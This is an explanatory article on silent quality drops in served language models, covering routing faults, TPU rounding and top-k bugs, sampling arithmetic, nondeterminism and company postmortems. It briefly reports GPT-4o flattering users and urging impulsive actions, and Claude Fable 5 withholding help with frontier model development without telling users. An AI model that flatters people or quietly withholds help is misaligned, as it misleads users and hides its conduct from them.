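# Silent quality degradations in served language models and their postmortems

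## What a served model consists of, and what counts as a silent degradation

A silent degradation is a drop in the quality of a language model's answers that produces no error message, failed request or alarm. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run their models on many machines and send the answers to users over the internet. Between 2024 and 2026, both companies discovered more than once that users had been getting worse answers while the service looked healthy. For several of these incidents, they published a postmortem, a written account of what failed, why nobody caught it and what will change.

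The model is only one part of what produces a chatbot's answer. Its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, stay fixed until the company retrains or replaces it, but the rest of the system changes all the time. When a chatbot seems to get worse, it is natural to suspect that the company has switched to a cheaper model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) flatly denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check this denial, but it is at least plausible, because changes elsewhere in the system could also make the answers worse.

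### The path of a message

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, to fix a bug. The message goes first to the harness, the product software that builds the model's input, keeps the history and runs tools such as a file editor. The harness attaches the earlier conversation and some settings, including reasoning effort, which governs how much the model thinks before it answers. Claude Code picks a default level and sends it with the request, according to Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. More thinking generally gives better output, so a lower default can weaken the answers without any change to the weights.

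Quality also depends on what the harness keeps of the conversation history. Claude Code normally preserves the model's earlier reasoning, so on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, Codex asks the model for a summary, clears the conversation and starts again from the summary. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with OpenAI's Codex team, reports that performance fell as the number of these summaries in a session grew.

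The system prompt contains the provider's standing instructions and comes before the user's words. It is ordinary prose, but small edits to it can have measurable effects. In April 2026, Anthropic linked a 3% drop on one of its tests to an instruction to keep replies short.

The request then reaches the provider's API, the entry point for other software. Tibo describes OpenAI's API as a proxy that turns a request into a stream of tokens for the model, then turns the model's tokens back into a format applications can use. The wording of the input can accidentally change by a few characters at this stage.

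Next, a router, or load balancer, picks a server. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and offers it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The company aims for equivalent quality everywhere. But servers can be configured differently, and a request sent to the wrong kind of server may get a worse answer, as happened to some Claude requests in August 2025.

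The server holds the weights and does the arithmetic. Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips, and a compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for each type of chip. Some steps use 16-bit numbers and others use 32-bit numbers, so a change in the compiler or its settings can alter the results slightly. The Codex team ran the same tests on each type of hardware, noticed slight performance problems on some older machines, and removed those machines from the fleet.

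In the last step, the server chooses a token, and it repeats this until the answer is complete. It then sends the text back to the harness. If the text contains a command, for instance to run a test, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the history and sends everything to the server again. Fixing a single bug may take many such rounds, and each round is another chance to encounter a fault.

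A served model has many parts that can change. To narrow their search in October 2025, the Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off, and were removing 80 more.

### How the model picks a token

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. Scores can be negative and do not add up to one, so the server converts them into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which Huyen (2024) sets out. With a temperature setting T included, the probability of token i with score x_i is

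p_i = exp(x_i / T) / Σ_j exp(x_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The server then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

Take a made-up vocabulary of four tokens and the opening "On a cloudless day the sky is".

| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 4 | 65.7% | 86.7% | 47.4% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
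| clear | 3 | 24.2% | 11.7% | 28.7% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| grey | 2 | 8.9% | 1.6% | 17.4% | 0 | 9.0% |
| cheese | 0 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 6.4% | 0 | 0 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips sampling and takes the most likely token, as in the Llama code that Mintlify documents.

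Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p, then rescales their probabilities to add up to one; the sampling code hosted by Morph follows this definition. In the table, "blue" and "clear" total 89.9%, so with p at 0.95, top-p also keeps "grey" but discards "cheese". Anthropic typically sets p at 0.99 or 0.999. At 0.99, top-p would also keep "cheese", since the other three tokens total only 98.8%.

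Cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens matters because an answer takes many draws, one per token. If each draw had a 1% chance of producing a nonsensical token, a 200-token answer would have an 87% chance of containing at least one.

Now suppose a fault removes "blue" from the list before the draw at T = 1. The other three probabilities rise to sum to 1, and "grey" goes from 8.9% to 25.9%. No step of the calculation fails. The user usually reads that the sky is clear, which is fine, but about a quarter of the time the answer is "grey", a fluent but wrong answer. In 2025, a fault in Anthropic's top-k code removed the most likely token in some requests.

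A degradation is a change in how often bad answers occur. Even a healthy model will occasionally answer "grey", so one bad answer is weak evidence of a degradation.

### What monitoring records

The operators of an online service ordinarily monitor how many requests fail, how long the rest take, and how often the service is available. A request counts as a success if a complete response in the expected form arrives on time, so the answers "grey" and "blue" both count, even if only one is correct. Ordinary monitoring doesn't compare responses with a known right answer or judge their content. The Codex team began their investigation because of public complaints, while their top-line product metrics showed no immediate sign of trouble.

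Companies' status pages show the difference. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) covers failed requests on June 16, 2026. Errors began at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic posted the first notice at 17:29. The final update lists an error rate of around 10%, the models affected in each of two phases, and an end time of 19:20.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) is much vaguer. On September 9, 2025, the company wrote that one fault had degraded "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, and that a separate fault had affected some requests from August 26 to September 5. It had opened the incident only the week before, about a month after the first fault began, and it credited detailed user reports with helping to find the bugs. Three days later it added another model to the list of affected models. The postmortem then reported that the first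 fault had affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, a larger share than "a small percentage" suggests.

Some quality entries are more precise. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), a copy of another Anthropic notice, gives a start of 17:30 UTC on August 25 and an end of 02:00 on August 28. Anthropic had traced that problem to a software rollout, which leaves timestamps.

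An entry's title doesn't reliably show which kind of incident it describes. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes elevated errors. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) mentions only "a potential issue", which could mean either kind.

### Where the definition draws the line

A degradation is silent, in the sense used here, if the provider's monitoring doesn't detect it, even if users complain. In February 2024, ChatGPT produced strings of words that made no sense because of faulty arithmetic on certain GPU configurations. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) opens with the company investigating reports of the problem, which suggests that it learned of the problem from users rather than from its own monitoring. If so, the incident counts as silent, although anyone could see that the answers were broken.

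The definition also applies regardless of cause or motive, so it covers training updates that change the weights as well as deliberate acts. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a passage in the Claude Fable 5 documentation saying that limits on the model's help with building frontier language models "will not be visible to the user". After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these limits visible.

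Outages are easy to detect because monitoring is designed to count failed requests. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) describes an outage in which most requests failed at one point, but it also lists a bug that gave users empty answers. If a server logs an empty answer as a completed request, that bug on its own would qualify as a silent degradation.

Slowness alone does not qualify either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 slowed down on January 21, 2026 because of too little computing capacity, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026), and operators measure delay directly. Codex is a harder case. Users complained that tasks took much longer, although the measured delay had improved over time. In a few of the sessions behind these complaints, the model was retrying tasks with ever longer time limits. Working this inefficiently can make a whole job slow even when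 each request is quick. If that behaviour became more common after a change, it would be a drop in quality that looks like a delay.

A change in tone counts as a degradation when it makes the answer worse for the person who asked. OpenAI's GPT-4o became markedly more flattering in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts and urged impulsive actions, which goes well beyond style. The "goblin" habit is a less clear case. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models began inserting the word into unrelated work, which OpenAI traced to its training rewards. Some people may enjoy this in casual chat, but it is a defect in a variable name, which other programmers have to read and understand.

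The lower default is the hardest case to call silent. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, it explained the change in a dialog inside the product, and users could switch back. The change still meets the definition because most users stayed on the new default and got somewhat worse answers, with no error or alarm. Most of the other incidents were accidents, while this was a known trade-off that the company later judged wrong.

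A change that makes answers different but no worse is not a silent degradation. The Codex team found two extra newline characters in the model's input and concluded after analysis that they did not affect performance. Repairs can also change answers. When Anthropic corrected its top-k code in 2025, it warned that results near the top-p threshold might shift slightly.

### Tests, releases and the incidents so far

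Companies have several ways to catch a bad change. One is an evaluation, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Before a release, OpenAI runs evaluations on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Its experts also talk to each new model in checks the company informally calls "vibe checks". An A/B test gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of everyone else.

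A canary deployment also starts with a small part of the traffic, but its purpose is to check whether a change breaks anything before it spreads. It will miss a silent degradation if engineers monitor only errors and latency. After its April 2026 incidents, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce a model's intelligence, along with soak periods, during which engineers observe a change before extending it to more traffic.

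A rollback returns the service to its previous version, but not always instantly. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o and first edited the system prompt as a stopgap.

Postmortems are voluntary, and some incidents never get one. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a blog post by Editor J (2026), reports that OpenAI's Codex lead announced fixes for two faults on social media in May 2026, without publicly explaining what they were. The table therefore lists only what companies or observers have made public.

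| Dates | Product | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 20–21, 2024 | ChatGPT | Wrong arithmetic on some GPUs produced nonsense | OpenAI |
| Apr 24–29, 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | A training update made the model flatter users | OpenAI |
| Aug 5–Sep 18, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Requests went to the wrong servers; main fix Sep 4 | Anthropic |
| Aug 25–Sep 2, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | A server misconfiguration put stray characters into answers | Anthropic |
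| Aug 25–Sep 12, 2025 | Claude Haiku 3.5, probably Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | A top-k fault dropped the likeliest token | Anthropic |
| Sep–Oct 2025 | Codex | Several small faults, no single large cause | Tibo |
| Late 2025–Apr 2026 | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Training rewards spread the "goblin" habit | Vaughan |
| Mar 4–Apr 7, 2026 | Claude Code | Lower default reasoning effort | Anthropic |
| Mar 26–Apr 10, 2026 | Claude Code | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Anthropic |
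| Apr 16–20, 2026 | Claude Code | A system prompt limit on length hurt coding | Anthropic |
| Mid-May 2026 | Codex (GPT-5.5) | Two unexplained faults over about 48 hours | Editor J |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Hidden limits on help with frontier model development | Fortune |

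## Requests sent to the wrong servers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic configured some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. According to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, a routing fault on August 5 began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers instead of the servers for ordinary requests, and those users got worse answers.

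A server that can read a million tokens can also read a thousand, so the misrouted requests did not fail.

### How the fault grew

The long context window went on sale on August 12, a week after the fault began. In *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025), Anthropic advertised it as five times the previous size, with room for more than 75,000 lines of code. Few customers could use it at first, and the people whose requests were misrouted had not asked for it. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that customers needed at least $400 in purchased API credits and had to add a special header, a line of settings, to each request.

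Anthropic launched the feature on its own API and on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, and added Google Cloud's Vertex AI on August 26. Misrouting began soon after the launch on each cloud service, on August 12 for Bedrock and August 27 for Vertex AI. Anthropic does not comment on this pattern, but the fault seems to have reached each cloud service along with the long-context servers.

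The fault stayed small for more than three weeks. On August 29, Anthropic made what it calls a routine change to load balancing, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went there, twenty times the original share.

Anthropic deployed corrected routing logic on September 4. It finished the rollout on its own platform and on Vertex AI by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18. The postmortem came out on September 17, so the Bedrock date was either a plan or a later addition. On September 9, before the rollout was complete, Anthropic's status page listed the Sonnet 4 problem as resolved. The company did not say how many requests were still sent to the wrong servers after September 4, and the number may have been negligible.

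### Three faults at once

While the routing fault was still active, Anthropic introduced two more faults. One put stray characters into answers, and the other, in the top-k code, sometimes removed the most likely token. The postmortem gives two start dates for the top-k fault, one day apart.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Aug 5 | Routing fault begins, at 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| Aug 12 | Long context launches; misrouting begins on Bedrock |
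| Aug 25 | Anthropic deploys the misconfiguration behind the stray characters |
| Aug 25 or 26 | Anthropic deploys the code change that sets off the top-k fault |
| Aug 27 | Misrouting begins on Vertex AI |
| Aug 28 | Stray characters end on Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 |
| Aug 29 | Load-balancing change makes the misrouting much worse |
| Aug 31 | Worst hour: 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
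| Sep 2 | Anthropic rolls back the misconfiguration; stray characters end on Sonnet 4 |
| Sep 4 | Anthropic deploys the routing fix and rolls back the top-k change on Haiku 3.5 |
| Sep 12 | Anthropic rolls back the top-k change on Opus 3 |
| Sep 16 | Routing fix complete on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI |
| Sep 18 | Routing fix complete on Bedrock |

Sonnet 4 was the most affected model. Between August 29 and September 2, its users faced the enlarged routing fault, the stray characters, and possibly the top-k fault.

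Anthropic's public notice about Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 also came out on August 29. In the copy kept by IsDown, Anthropic says it has already reversed the faulty rollout for Opus 4.1. The problems on Sonnet 4 were about to get much worse, though a customer who read the notice could reasonably have concluded that the trouble was nearly over.

### Which users the fault reached

Of the three faults, only the routing fault affected customers of the outside cloud services. On Bedrock, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, compared with 16% at the August 31 peak. A company that used Sonnet 4 through Google could accurately report no problems while many Claude Code users were getting bad answers.

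About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This is far above 0.8%, and also above the 16% peak, because those figures are shares of requests, and someone who sends many requests is more likely to have at least one misrouted.

The 30% figure is a poor guide to how badly any one user was affected, because it counts a user with one misrouted message in a thousand the same as a user whose requests were misrouted all week. Anthropic acknowledges that some users were affected more than others because its routing is "sticky". After one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too.

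### Sticky routing

Sticky routing sends successive requests from the same client to the same server. Modal, a cloud computing company, offers it to customers as a way to make language models faster.

The gain comes from caching. Before a model can write its next token, it has to process the whole conversation so far, and a server can keep the intermediate results of that work in memory. If a conversation has reached 40,000 tokens and the user adds a question of 100 tokens, the server that handled the previous turn has to process only the 100 new tokens, while a server without the stored results would have to process all 40,100. Another infrastructure company's guide, TrueFoundry's *Sticky routing*, recommends the method for the same reason.

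Both companies choose the server by hashing. The software converts the client's identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier, and this number determines the server. Modal warns customers that a request may still go to a different server and that they should not rely on stickiness for correct results. Anthropic has not published its method or how long its users typically stayed on the same server.

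A made-up case shows how much stickiness matters. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 messages each, 0.8% of the messages go to the wrong servers, and every misrouted message gets a bad answer. Then 400 of the 50,000 messages get bad answers, however the router distributes the misrouted messages among users.

If the router picks a server independently for each message, each message has a 99.2% chance of reaching the right server. A user who sends 50 messages has a 0.992^50, or about 67%, chance that all of them do. Out of 1,000 such users, about 331 get at least one bad answer, and about 270 of those get exactly one.

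With fully sticky routing, the router assigns each user to a server only once, so eight of 1,000 users get only bad answers and the other 992 get no bad answers.

Real systems probably fall in between. Suppose each person's 50 messages form five conversations of ten, and the router picks a server at the start of each conversation. The chance that at least one of a person's conversations goes to the wrong server is 1 − 0.992^5, or about 4%. The table also shows the same calculations for a misrouted share of 16%.

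| When the router picks a server | Users hit at 0.8% | Bad answers for each | Users hit at 16% | Bad answers for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For every message | 331 | 1.2 | nearly 1,000 | 8 |
| Once per conversation | 39 | 10 | 582 | 14 |
| Once per user | 8 | 50 | 160 | 50 |

Complaints would differ a great deal between independent and sticky routing, even at the same share of misrouted traffic. If each message were routed independently and 0.8% were misrouted, a third of users would get an odd answer or two, try again and almost certainly get a good one. Few would bother to report it. With fully sticky routing, eight in every thousand users would get bad answers on every retry and insist that the model had become useless. Anyone else who tested their prompts would probably find nothing wrong.

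The fault affected about 30% of Claude Code users, although misrouted requests peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If each user had stayed with one server throughout, the share of users affected could hardly have exceeded that peak. The router therefore probably moved users between servers from time to time, unless the fault hit Claude Code harder than other Sonnet 4 traffic.

Choosing a server anew for every request doesn't fit well either. At the 0.8% rate, a user would have a 30% chance of hitting the fault after 45 requests and a 98% chance after 500. Fixing a single bug can take many requests, so regular users must have sent far more than 45 in a month. Routing that kept a user on the same servers for about a session would fit better. At the 16% rate, a user would have a 29% chance of reaching the wrong servers in two sessions.

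### What Anthropic left unexplained

The largest gap in the postmortem is that Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. It describes the servers only as configured for the one-million-token window.

Kellogg (2025), an outside commentator, presumed in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the wrong servers ran a model with different mid-training, an intermediate stage of training that developers can use to teach a model to handle long texts. If he is right, customers who asked for Sonnet 4 got one of two sets of weights under the same name.

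The cause could also be how the servers ran the model. A language model encodes each token's position in the text, and a common way to extend its context is to rescale these positions. Fixed scaling also applies to short texts and can make the model somewhat worse at them. Anthropic has not confirmed either explanation.

Anthropic's fix sent short requests back to the ordinary servers, which solved the problem if the long-context servers were worse only at short inputs. If those servers had a more general defect, customers who were paying for the long context window would still have been getting worse answers. The postmortem includes nothing on the quality of answers to long requests.

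Anthropic also did not publish how much worse the answers were. It described visible symptoms of the stray-character fault but gave no example or test score for the routing fault. The share of answers that a user would have recognised as bad is unknown, but probably lower than the 16% of requests that went to the wrong servers.

The purpose of the load-balancing change is also unclear. Operators often make such changes to relieve busy machines, so demand may have contributed indirectly to the fault, even if nobody at Anthropic chose to lower quality. But the worst hour fell on the Sunday of the US Labor Day weekend, when programmers were presumably sending less work than usual. Kellogg appreciated the detail in the postmortem but thought users were owed more.

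### The GPT-5 launch

Two days after Anthropic's fault began, the router in OpenAI's ChatGPT also failed. This router selected which model to use, whereas Anthropic's selected a server for a model that the user or the harness had already chosen.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, was a set of models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them for each question. The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data such as how often users switched models manually.

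Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that users soon posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in maths and geography. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced in full that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before and had been out of action "for a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". TechCrunch's *Sam Altman addresses ‘bumpy’ GPT-5 rollout* reports that he added in a Reddit question session that "we had a sev", engineers' shorthand for a serious incident.

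In this case, the answers got worse because some questions that should have gone to the reasoning model never reached it. Altman's post is much less detailed than Anthropic's postmortem. It omits when the breakdown started and ended, what share of questions it affected, and what caused it.

It is also unclear whether this failure was silent. The word "sev" suggests that OpenAI's engineers had declared an incident, but they may have done so because of an alarm or because of the complaints. IsDown's *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's status page entry for August 7, covers about six hours of errors and does not mention the router. The broken router may have caused those errors as well as the poor answers, or the two problems may have happened on the same day by coincidence.

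The router broke on launch day, so users had no earlier experience of GPT-5 to compare with and could not tell a broken router from a disappointing model. Axios judged that GPT-5's fast, non-reasoning model was a much smaller advance than its reasoning model, so users whose questions were correctly sent to the fast model might still have been disappointed.

A router can also send questions to the wrong model when it is working as designed. In the same post, Altman announced changes to the "decision boundary", the point at which the router treats a question as hard enough for the reasoning model. If OpenAI sets that point too high, hard questions routinely go to the fast model. Setting it too low makes easy questions take longer and use more computing power than they need.

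Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. A label showing the model's name can help users notice when a question goes to the fast model by mistake. It would not have helped Anthropic's customers, because the right and wrong servers both used the name Sonnet 4.

OpenAI has since given users more of the choice. In December 2025, it stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and its cheaper Go plan to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. With GPT-6, users can set how much reasoning ChatGPT does, according to OpenAI's help pages, though the available levels depend on their plan.

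## Errors in computing and choosing the next token

The other two faults in Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, the stray characters and the lost top token, degraded answers even when a request reached the right server. Both occurred on Google's TPU chips.

### Thai words in English answers

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. During token generation, a performance optimisation then sometimes assigned a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context. Replies to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic gives the example of "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of an answer. The fault also caused obvious syntax errors in code.

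Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the problem until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2. The company has not published what share of answers contained stray characters, or what exactly went wrong in the optimisation.

Top-k and top-p don't protect against this kind of error, because they discard tokens with a low probability and here the wrong token had a high probability. A model that writes many languages has a single vocabulary for all of them, so a token given a high probability by mistake can easily be in a foreign script.

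### How rounding can lose the best token

The top-k fault has a longer history, which begins with rounding. Computers store fractions in a form like scientific notation, with some bits for the size of the number and others for its digits. The 32-bit format, fp32, has 23 bits for the digits, while bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has only seven. Numbers in bf16 take up half the memory and chips can process them faster, but they are much less precise. For example, 1.00012 becomes 1.00012004 in fp32 and 1.0 in bf16 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*).

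The bf16 format has seven fraction bits, which give 128 steps between one power of two and the next. Neighbouring values between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart, so every probability from roughly 0.4092 to 0.4111 rounds to 0.41015625.

Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format. The TPU's vector processor natively uses fp32, so XLA, the compiler for these chips, can save time by keeping some operations in fp32 instead of rounding their results to bf16. The setting that permits this, xla_allow_excess_precision, is on by default. The extra precision is usually desirable, but it causes errors when two steps need to use the same value and only one of them has rounded it.

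In a made-up example, the best token has a probability of 0.4102 and the runner-up 0.4099, and both round to 0.41015625 in bf16. The temperature is zero, and the software looks for the best token by finding the largest probability and keeping only tokens whose probability is at least that large.

| Largest probability, as stored | Tokens' probabilities, as stored | Tokens that pass |
|---|---|---|
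| bf16: 0.41015625 | bf16: 0.41015625 and 0.41015625 | Both, in a tie |
| fp32: 0.4102 | fp32: 0.4102 and 0.4099 | The best token |
| bf16: 0.41015625 | fp32: 0.4102 and 0.4099 | The best token |
| fp32: 0.4102 | bf16: 0.41015625 and 0.41015625 | Neither |

In the last row, the filter drops the best token because 0.41015625 is less than 0.4102. It also drops the runner-up, which leaves the list empty, and the server's next output depends on how the rest of the code handles an empty list.

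The best token passes or fails depending on which way its probability rounds, not on how close the runner-up is. It would still fail if the runner-up were at 0.05. If the best token were at 0.4100, its probability would round up to 0.41015625 and it would pass. The filter would therefore work for some tokens and fail for others, and people reading the answers could not see why.

Anthropic's real code is more complicated, partly because it has to sort probabilities stored on different chips. But the root cause was a mismatch of this kind. Operations that should have produced the same most probable token gave different results because they ran at different precisions, so the token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

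Software can avoid the mismatch by using one format throughout. The TPU code of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, converts all the scores to 32 bits before it chooses a token. Every later step then compares the same numbers, although the conversion doesn't restore digits lost to earlier rounding.

### The workaround and what it hid

Anthropic first encountered the problem in December 2024, when it found that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The illustration suggests that the error would show up there because only the top token counts at temperature zero. The cut-off can then lie exactly at that token's probability, where the smallest rounding difference decides whether the token is kept. At ordinary settings, the cut-off usually falls among unlikely tokens, and losing one of those hardly matters.

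The company deployed a workaround, which stayed in place for eight months. By August 11, 2025, its engineers had a minimal program that reproduced the problem and had traced it to the precision setting. XLA was behaving as designed. The engineers then rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and to handle probabilities near the top-p threshold better. They released the rewrite in the last week of August and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem's root cause.

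They had fixed one cause. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in another operation, called approximate top-k.

Picking the largest values out of a long list is slow on chips designed mainly for multiplying matrices, so engineers often use an approximation. In one common design, the software divides the tokens into many groups, keeps the largest value from each group and sorts only those. This can drop a fairly likely token if a more likely one is in the same group. A correct version of this method can't drop the most likely token, because that token always has the largest value in its group. Anthropic had accepted the approximation believing that any errors would affect the least likely tokens. But the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

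It is less clear how the workaround hid this. Perhaps it put the top token back on the list no matter which step had lost it. If so, it protected against every cause of the symptom, including undiscovered ones, while the rewrite protected only against the cause the engineers understood. Removing a workaround after a proper repair is normally good practice, and a test for the December problem would presumably have passed, since that problem was gone.

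Losing the top token did the most harm when the model was most certain of it. If two words fit a sentence about equally well, losing one leaves the other, and the reader notices nothing. But in a computer program, the model may give a closing bracket a probability of 99.9%. If the bracket is lost, the server has to choose among tokens that share the remaining 0.1%, and the program probably won't run.

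### Why the fault came and went

The approximate top-k fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together. Servers batch requests because reading the weights from memory takes about as long for one request as for many.

Anthropic does not explain why batch size mattered, but compilers commonly generate different instructions for data of different shapes, and a batch of eight requests has a different shape from a batch of 64. A defect in the instructions for one shape has no effect when the server uses another. Batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

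The fault also changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. Compiler behaviour is again a likely reason. To save time, a compiler often merges neighbouring operations so that the chip doesn't have to write out the intermediate results. A debugging tool that displays one of those results forces the compiler to split the merged operation, which changes the instructions and sometimes the rounding. Turning on the tools to look at the fault could therefore make it disappear. The test program that Anthropic sent to the XLA engineers also gave correct results on CPUs, so a check on an ordinary computer would have missed the fault.

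Anthropic first observed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there. It later connected Opus 3 to the fault after noticing that user reports about that model fitted the same pattern. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's status page had listed Sonnet 4 as affected on September 9 without expressing any doubt. In the postmortem eight days later, Anthropic said only that it believed Sonnet 4 was affected. That belief may well be right, because failing to reproduce such an erratic fault is weak evidence that it was absent.

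Anthropic eventually gave up the approximation and switched to an exact top-k.

### Why a healthy server gives different answers

On most servers, sending the same prompt twice at temperature zero and comparing the answers doesn't reveal such a fault, because the answers differ even when nothing is wrong.

The clearest demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

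Rounding is again the underlying cause, because it makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1230, it rounds 1234 to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 8 to 1230, it rounds 1238 to 1240.

The order of the additions changes because the batch size changes. Many people had assumed that it changes because a chip does thousands of additions in parallel and some happen to finish sooner than others, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation mostly fails for language models. Its researchers ran the same matrix multiplication repeatedly on a GPU and got the same result every time, down to the last bit.

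A kernel, the low-level routine that carries out one operation on the chip, divides its work according to the batch size. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can do all of a request's additions itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds up the partial results. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) includes an example from the code for attention, the operation through which a model uses earlier tokens. In that code, the number of parts depends directly on the batch size.

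The resulting differences are tiny at first. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how they pass from layer to layer and from token to token until they eventually change a token. The answers can then diverge completely, because the model chooses each new token based on the ones before it.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the server can be deterministic, producing the same answers whenever it gets the same batch. But a user controls only one request in the batch, so the answer to that request can still vary. Fixing the random seed, the number that makes a computer's random draws repeatable, does not prevent this, because the variation comes from the probabilities, not the draw.

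Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, and a sub-network may be able to process only a limited number of tokens at once. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the sub-networks a token passes through can therefore depend on other people's requests.

### How large the normal variation is

Rounding changes which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at a point where two runs of the same question diverged. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

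A single bf16 rounding step would produce a lead about as large as the one in the first run. The model's raw scores are often much larger than one, and between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.125 apart. Under softmax, that difference makes one token e^0.125, or about 1.13, times as likely as the other, which matches the first run's ratio of 49.75 to 43.91.

Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect on test results. They ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across these setups, in percentage points, for two of the models on two sets of mathematics problems.

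| Model | Test | bf16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0 |

The first model is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so it has many more chances to hit a near-tie. Its answers to the AIME questions also varied in length, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

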